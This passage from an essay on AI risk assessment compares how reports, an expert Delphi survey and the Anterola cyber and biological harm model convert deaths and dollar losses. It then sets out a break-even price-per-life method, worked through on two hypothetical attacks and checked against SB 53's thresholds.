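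These figures are hard to compare. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. The first pandemic would kill more than a hundred times as many people, yet the figures make it appear only about eight times as bad as the second. The estimate for the email assistant counts only medical bills, so it leaves out the anxiety itself.

The report's main classification hardly depends on the prices it puts on lives. Losses below about $1.4 billion count as "deviation", extinction counts as "strict" loss of control, and everything in between counts as "bounded" loss of control. A pandemic that killed 2 billion people would pass $1.4 billion at any price above 70 cents per life. The prices matter if someone uses the figures to decide how much worse one scenario is than another. The report acknowledges that economic cost may not be the best measure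 and suggests two alternatives, a scale of damage to health and a measure of wellbeing.

### A survey in which the levels do not match

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause different levels of harm in the next five years. The experts gave their estimates over three rounds in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers.

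The survey defined the levels by several measures at once, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. Dividing the financial losses by the number of deaths gives a very low dollar value per life.

| Level | Harm to people | Financial loss | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | About $1 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | $10,000 at the upper limits |
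| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

At a VSL of $14.2 million, 1 million deaths are equivalent to $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times the financial threshold for a catastrophe. That threshold, $100 billion, is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths. The financial levels also leave a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so it is unclear where a $50 billion loss belongs.

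The survey's experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. This does not mean a 10 percent chance of a million deaths, because a $100 billion loss was also enough to count as a catastrophe. Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, only slightly less than that threshold. Five risks stayed above 10 percent even if people took practical steps to reduce them. One of the five was inequality and unemployment, which could easily cost $100 billion without killing anyone directly.

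Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions at each level may not be equivalent. In their example, permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also note that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to estimate, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10 percent line. The risk ranking may still be useful, but the percentages can't show how many deaths the experts expected. A future survey could include separate questions about a million deaths and a $100 billion loss.

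### Separate units for cyber and biological harm

Anterola and colleagues avoid converting at all. In their proposals for common safety thresholds, they measure harm from cyberattacks in dollars and harm from biological attacks in casualties. Both use the same formula:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then compare each result with the matching half of SB 53's definition. They could have converted casualties into dollars using the Department of Transportation's VSL, but they see no need to add a "contestable conversion parameter."

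Keeping deaths and dollars separate makes sense, because most cyberattacks cost money and most biological attacks are meant to hurt people. Little was lost by not converting between them, since there was no casualty total to convert. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts and the harm from each were not estimated. But a government with one budget for both dangers would still have to compare them.

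Two dollar figures can also differ in what they count. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year. This yearly total isn't directly comparable to SB 53's $1 billion test, which counts damage from a single incident. They warn that most of the harm comes from small crimes and that passing $1 billion a year doesn't mean any one attack would do so. Their starting point, an estimate of $500 billion for yearly cybercrime worldwide, also includes spending on defence, which SB 53 doesn't count.

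The details of their model show how large the difference is. The biggest part of the increase is 16 million extra attempts to steal passwords and take over accounts. With a 12 percent chance of success and $10,000 lost each time, this comes to

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

Only two of the ten types of attack do more than $1 billion of damage on average. Disruption of critical infrastructure does $3 billion, and attacks that compromise systems across a whole country do $10 billion. The model would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two types a year, or about one every 380 years. They would account for about $10 million of the $67.9 billion.

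The figures are averages, so some attacks of the other types would also exceed $1 billion. In the model, breaking into a widely used supplier does $500 million of damage on average, and AI would add about one such attack every three years. These inputs are rough assumptions that Anterola and colleagues chose to illustrate the method, so the numbers aren't forecasts. But they show that what matters for SB 53 is how often a very large attack would happen, which can't be determined from a yearly total.

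### How to compare mixed harms

Nobody has to settle the price of a life before comparing disasters. A company or agency can do the comparison in three steps:

1. Report deaths, serious injuries and dollars separately, and specify whether they come from one incident or a whole year.
2. State the price per death, its source and year, the weight of an injury, and what the dollar figure includes. If that figure already puts a price on deaths, don't add them again.
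3. Find the price at which the conclusion changes, and check whether it falls within a reasonable range.

The price in the third step is

break-even price = difference in dollar losses ÷ difference in life-equivalents

Life-equivalents again count a serious injury as 0.105 of a death. Suppose an agency can prevent only one of two attacks:

| | Attack on a chemical plant | Attack on a power grid |
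|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30 | 4 |
| Serious injuries | 60 | 10 |
| Property damage | $100 million | $900 million |
| Life-equivalents | 36.3 | 5.05 |
| Total at $14.2 million per death | $615 million | $972 million |

SB 53 covers only the attack on the chemical plant, which has 90 casualties. At the Department of Transportation's VSL, however, the attack on the grid is worse. The break-even price is

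($900 million − $100 million) ÷ (36.3 − 5.05) = $25.6 million per death

The attack on the grid is therefore worse at any price per life below $25.6 million, which includes the whole HHS range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million and SB 53's $20 million. At OpenAI's most likely ratio of $100 million, the attack on the chemical plant is worse. A reader who would use $30 million can see that they disagree with HHS about which attack is worse because they put a higher price on a life.

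The agency should vary the other uncertain inputs too. If the injuries are severe, each counts as 0.266 of a death, and the break-even price falls to $20.4 million, which is inside the HHS range. The answer then depends on which price the agency chooses, so it should publish both answers and explain its choice.

Anterola and colleagues test their own results in a similar way, changing their estimate of yearly cybercrime from $500 billion to $100 billion and then to $1 trillion. The extra harm from public access to the model ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion a year, and even the low end is above their $1 billion reference point. If only approved customers can use the model, the range is $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion. That is below the reference point, but they consider this result much less secure because it also depends on untested guesses about how well the company can keep criminals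 out.

Publishing the steps also lets readers catch mistakes. In one scenario from Stix and colleagues, AI systems cause long blackouts in Europe and the United States. The lower cost estimate appears as $0.82 billion, but the calculation multiplies 82 million megawatt-hours of missing electricity by $10,000 each, which is $0.82 trillion. The final average of $2.26 trillion uses the correct number, so the error doesn't affect it.
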